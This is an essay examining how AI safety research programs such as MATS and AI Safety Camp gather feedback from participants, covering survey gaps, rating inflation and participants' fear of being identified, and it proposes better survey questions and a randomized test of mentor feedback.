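Those who do write about leaving mostly blame money and jobs. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a programmer known online as rmoehn describes four years of trying to become a researcher, says that people "treated me well" and names funding as the main requirement. rmoehn wrote software in the hope of being hired by one organisation, and improved another's software even after it had turned them down. An early, frank assessment of rmoehn's chances might have saved some of that time, but someone would have had to be confident enough to give it.

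Rejected applicants usually get no feedback. One person commented on a call for applications from ERA (2025) that they hadn't got past a recorded video interview, a format they weren't used to. They had heard that more than 3,000 people had applied for 30 places. When they entered these numbers into a language model, the output described the result as "statistics" rather than a rejection. This is comforting and mostly true, but it doesn't help them decide whether to practise video interviews, learn more about AI safety or do something else.

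A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* regretted that people often treat training in AI safety as an all-or-nothing bet, and suggested that someone who hadn't succeeded as a safety researcher could still help train newcomers, comment on other people's proposals or do outreach. Programs could easily make the same point in a rejection letter or a final meeting, which would soften the bad news without hiding it.

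### Is neglect really more common than harshness?

In the published comments, participants complained about too little guidance more often than about harsh criticism. Rocket and colleagues quote three participants from the winter round who thought their mentors had added a small portion of the program's value or less. All three wanted more involvement or direction, and none described an unkind mentor. In the 2018 camp survey, 19 people answered a question about whether teams had enough support to get started. About half wanted more guidance, contact or structure, and nobody complained that advisers had been too critical. One team was surprised by how detailed the feedback from its three advisers was. A participant elsewhere had been led to expect more help from senior researchers than they got.

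Some of this difference is probably real, since mentors are busy and can't criticize work harshly if they haven't looked at it. But participants can also complain about neglect more safely, because "I wish she had had more time" sounds much less like an accusation than "she made me feel stupid."

Participants also had few chances to report harshness in these surveys. MATS asked how effectively mentors communicated and how much value they added, but its retrospectives contain no results on whether mentors were harsh. In 2024, MATS asked alumni whether the program had hurt outcomes such as job offers and publications. The answers would show a lost publication but could easily leave out that a participant had stopped sharing ideas.

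In 2018, AI Safety Camp asked participants whether another participant had had a large negative effect on their experience, but didn't ask the same about advisers. To protect people's privacy, the organisers left out some answers and paraphrased others in a more neutral tone, so their account is a poor record of how harsh anyone was.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, reports very few negative experiences, all involving frustration with how well a project succeeded or a team was organised. Arb heard from 24 people, about 10% of all participants, and promised not to share their stories without permission. If one participant in 20 had been badly hurt by a mentor's tone, a random sample of 24 would include none of them 29% of the time. If only half of them were willing to say so, the sample would yield no such complaint 54% of the time. Arb also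 assumed in its estimates that the camp had no negative effects on participants, so it wasn't trying to measure them.

A rating can miss harshness even when everyone answers honestly. A participant might give a harsh mentor a 9 because they learned a lot, or a gentle one a 6 because they learned nothing. The surveys are decent evidence that neglect is common, but very weak evidence about how rare harshness is.

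### Who is missing from the surveys

Non-response isn't a serious problem in the MATS winter survey, since 61 of the 63 participants answered at least one question about what they had valued. It matters much more in the alumni survey, which 46% of alumni completed. Among those respondents, 72% valued mentorship highly, but the share among all alumni could range from 33%, if no non-respondents did, to 87%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who felt neglected or left the field had less reason to fill in a form from MATS.

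The 2024 extension survey has a similar gap. Almost half of the 36 participants were remote, but the 16 replies MATS received came mainly from people who worked at its London office. Remote participants are the most likely to go without casual help, so having few replies from them makes the program look better at providing it than it was.

Sometimes nobody collects this information. BASIS (2023), the Berkeley student group that ran SPAR's first round, reported on 38 participants and 12 supervising researchers but gave no ratings from either group. The organisers spent little time overseeing projects mid-semester and acknowledged that this made them less able to notice which ones were going off track. A neglected team could therefore have gone unnoticed both during the program and after it.

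Most people who seek feedback never get into a program, so participant surveys don't include them. The figures above leave out, for example, anyone who stopped applying because a researcher dismissed their idea. Participants' satisfaction therefore doesn't show that the field treats newcomers well.

### Fear of being identified

MATS staff could identify who gave at least some answers. In summer 2023, they checked an unusually high answer with the participant who gave it. They also matched each person's answers from the start and end of the program. Matching answers is a sensible way to measure change, but a participant who has just criticised a mentor might prefer that nobody could trace the criticism to them.

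Participants have good reasons to keep their mentors' goodwill. When MATS asked alumni in the third quarter of 2025 how the program had helped them, 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor and 32 mentioned better research or technical skills. A participant who expects to need a reference soon will probably understate a bad mentor's faults, for example by saying the mentor was busy.

In a discussion under one of its funding appeals, AI Safety Camp invited people to share setbacks and negative experiences so that it could prevent them next time, and said it hoped Arb's survey would bring out more. The invitation seems sincere, but former participants would have had to criticise the camp in front of its donors, and those who were grateful to the organisers may have preferred to say nothing.

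### What an 8 out of 10 means

The MATS summer 2023 retrospective reported that mentors rated their enthusiasm for participants' research at 7 or higher in 94% of cases. Vaniver, a commenter, objected that people generally treat a 7 or 8 as neutral, so the result looked more like 6% of participants failing than 94% succeeding. MATS pointed out that it had defined a 5 as on the fence and a 10 as very disappointed if the research stopped. A commenter replied that people inflate their scores even when the form defines them. The commenter accepted that the share of 9s and 10s was good, but thought the summary was meant to oversell the program and that MATS should just report averages.

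The argument about mentors' ratings also applies to participants' ratings. MATS also reports a net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who give a 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give a 6 or lower. In summer 2023, the program scored 69 and mentors scored 29, although their average ratings were much closer, at 8.9 and 8.0. A score of 29 would result if, for example, 45% of participants gave their mentor a 9 or 10 and 16% gave a 6 or lower. In a group of 60, about ten people would have found their mentor mediocre or worse, which is easy to miss when looking only at the average.

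Reporting only the average, as the commenter wanted, would therefore hide the people a program most needs to hear about. A program should publish the whole distribution, including how many people gave a 5 or less.

Programs also can't infer from high ratings how much the feedback helped, because nobody knows how participants would have done with less of it. In an optional survey that summer, all 17 people who replied said they would have spent the time less usefully without MATS. They were comparing a funded research program with whatever else they might have done, so their answers reflect the stipend, the office and the people around them as well as the mentor. The 2025 alumni survey doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because alumni could credit skills, connections, a stronger résumé or a reference, and feedback may have contributed to all of these.

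### Questions that would reveal more

Programs would learn more by asking participants about particular events than by asking for another score. Participants can usually remember what a comment led them to do, even if they can't say what percentage of the program's value came from it.

| Question | What a program could learn |
|---|---|
| Which comment most changed what you did next, and who made it? | Whether useful feedback comes from mentors, managers or peers |
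| When did you need feedback and not get it? What did you do? | How much neglect costs, and who fills the gap |
| What important advice did you follow without understanding the reasons? | How often participants defer |
| What did you disagree with, and did you say so? | Whether participants feel free to argue |
| Did any comment make you less willing to show unfinished work? What was it? | Whether harshness or embarrassment is hiding problems |
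| What did you hear too late? | Whether mentors keep their doubts to themselves |

Each question should ask about one thing. The 2018 camp survey asked whether teams had enough support and then, in smaller print, whether the organisers should have done more. One participant complained that nobody could tell what an answer of "no" would mean.

Programs should ask participants what helped or discouraged them in a survey in the third week, when there is still time to fix problems, and in another about six months after the program ends, when participants depend less on their mentor. Somebody outside the program should collect the answers about mentors and pass them on only in batches from at least five participants. A mentor with two participants per round would have to wait three rounds for a report, so that person needs permission to act sooner if an answer describes serious mistreatment. People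 who left early should get the same questions, and a program could send a short version to a random sample of rejected applicants.

To find out whether more feedback helps, a program would need to give it to some people and not others. It could offer a random half of its participants an extra call about their project in the third week, then have judges who don't know who got the call score everyone's next draft. If judges' scores typically vary by about 1.5 points out of 10, detecting a half-point improvement would take roughly 140 people in each group. MATS would need three rounds of its current size to reach that number. A smaller program could join with others that use the same questions and judges.
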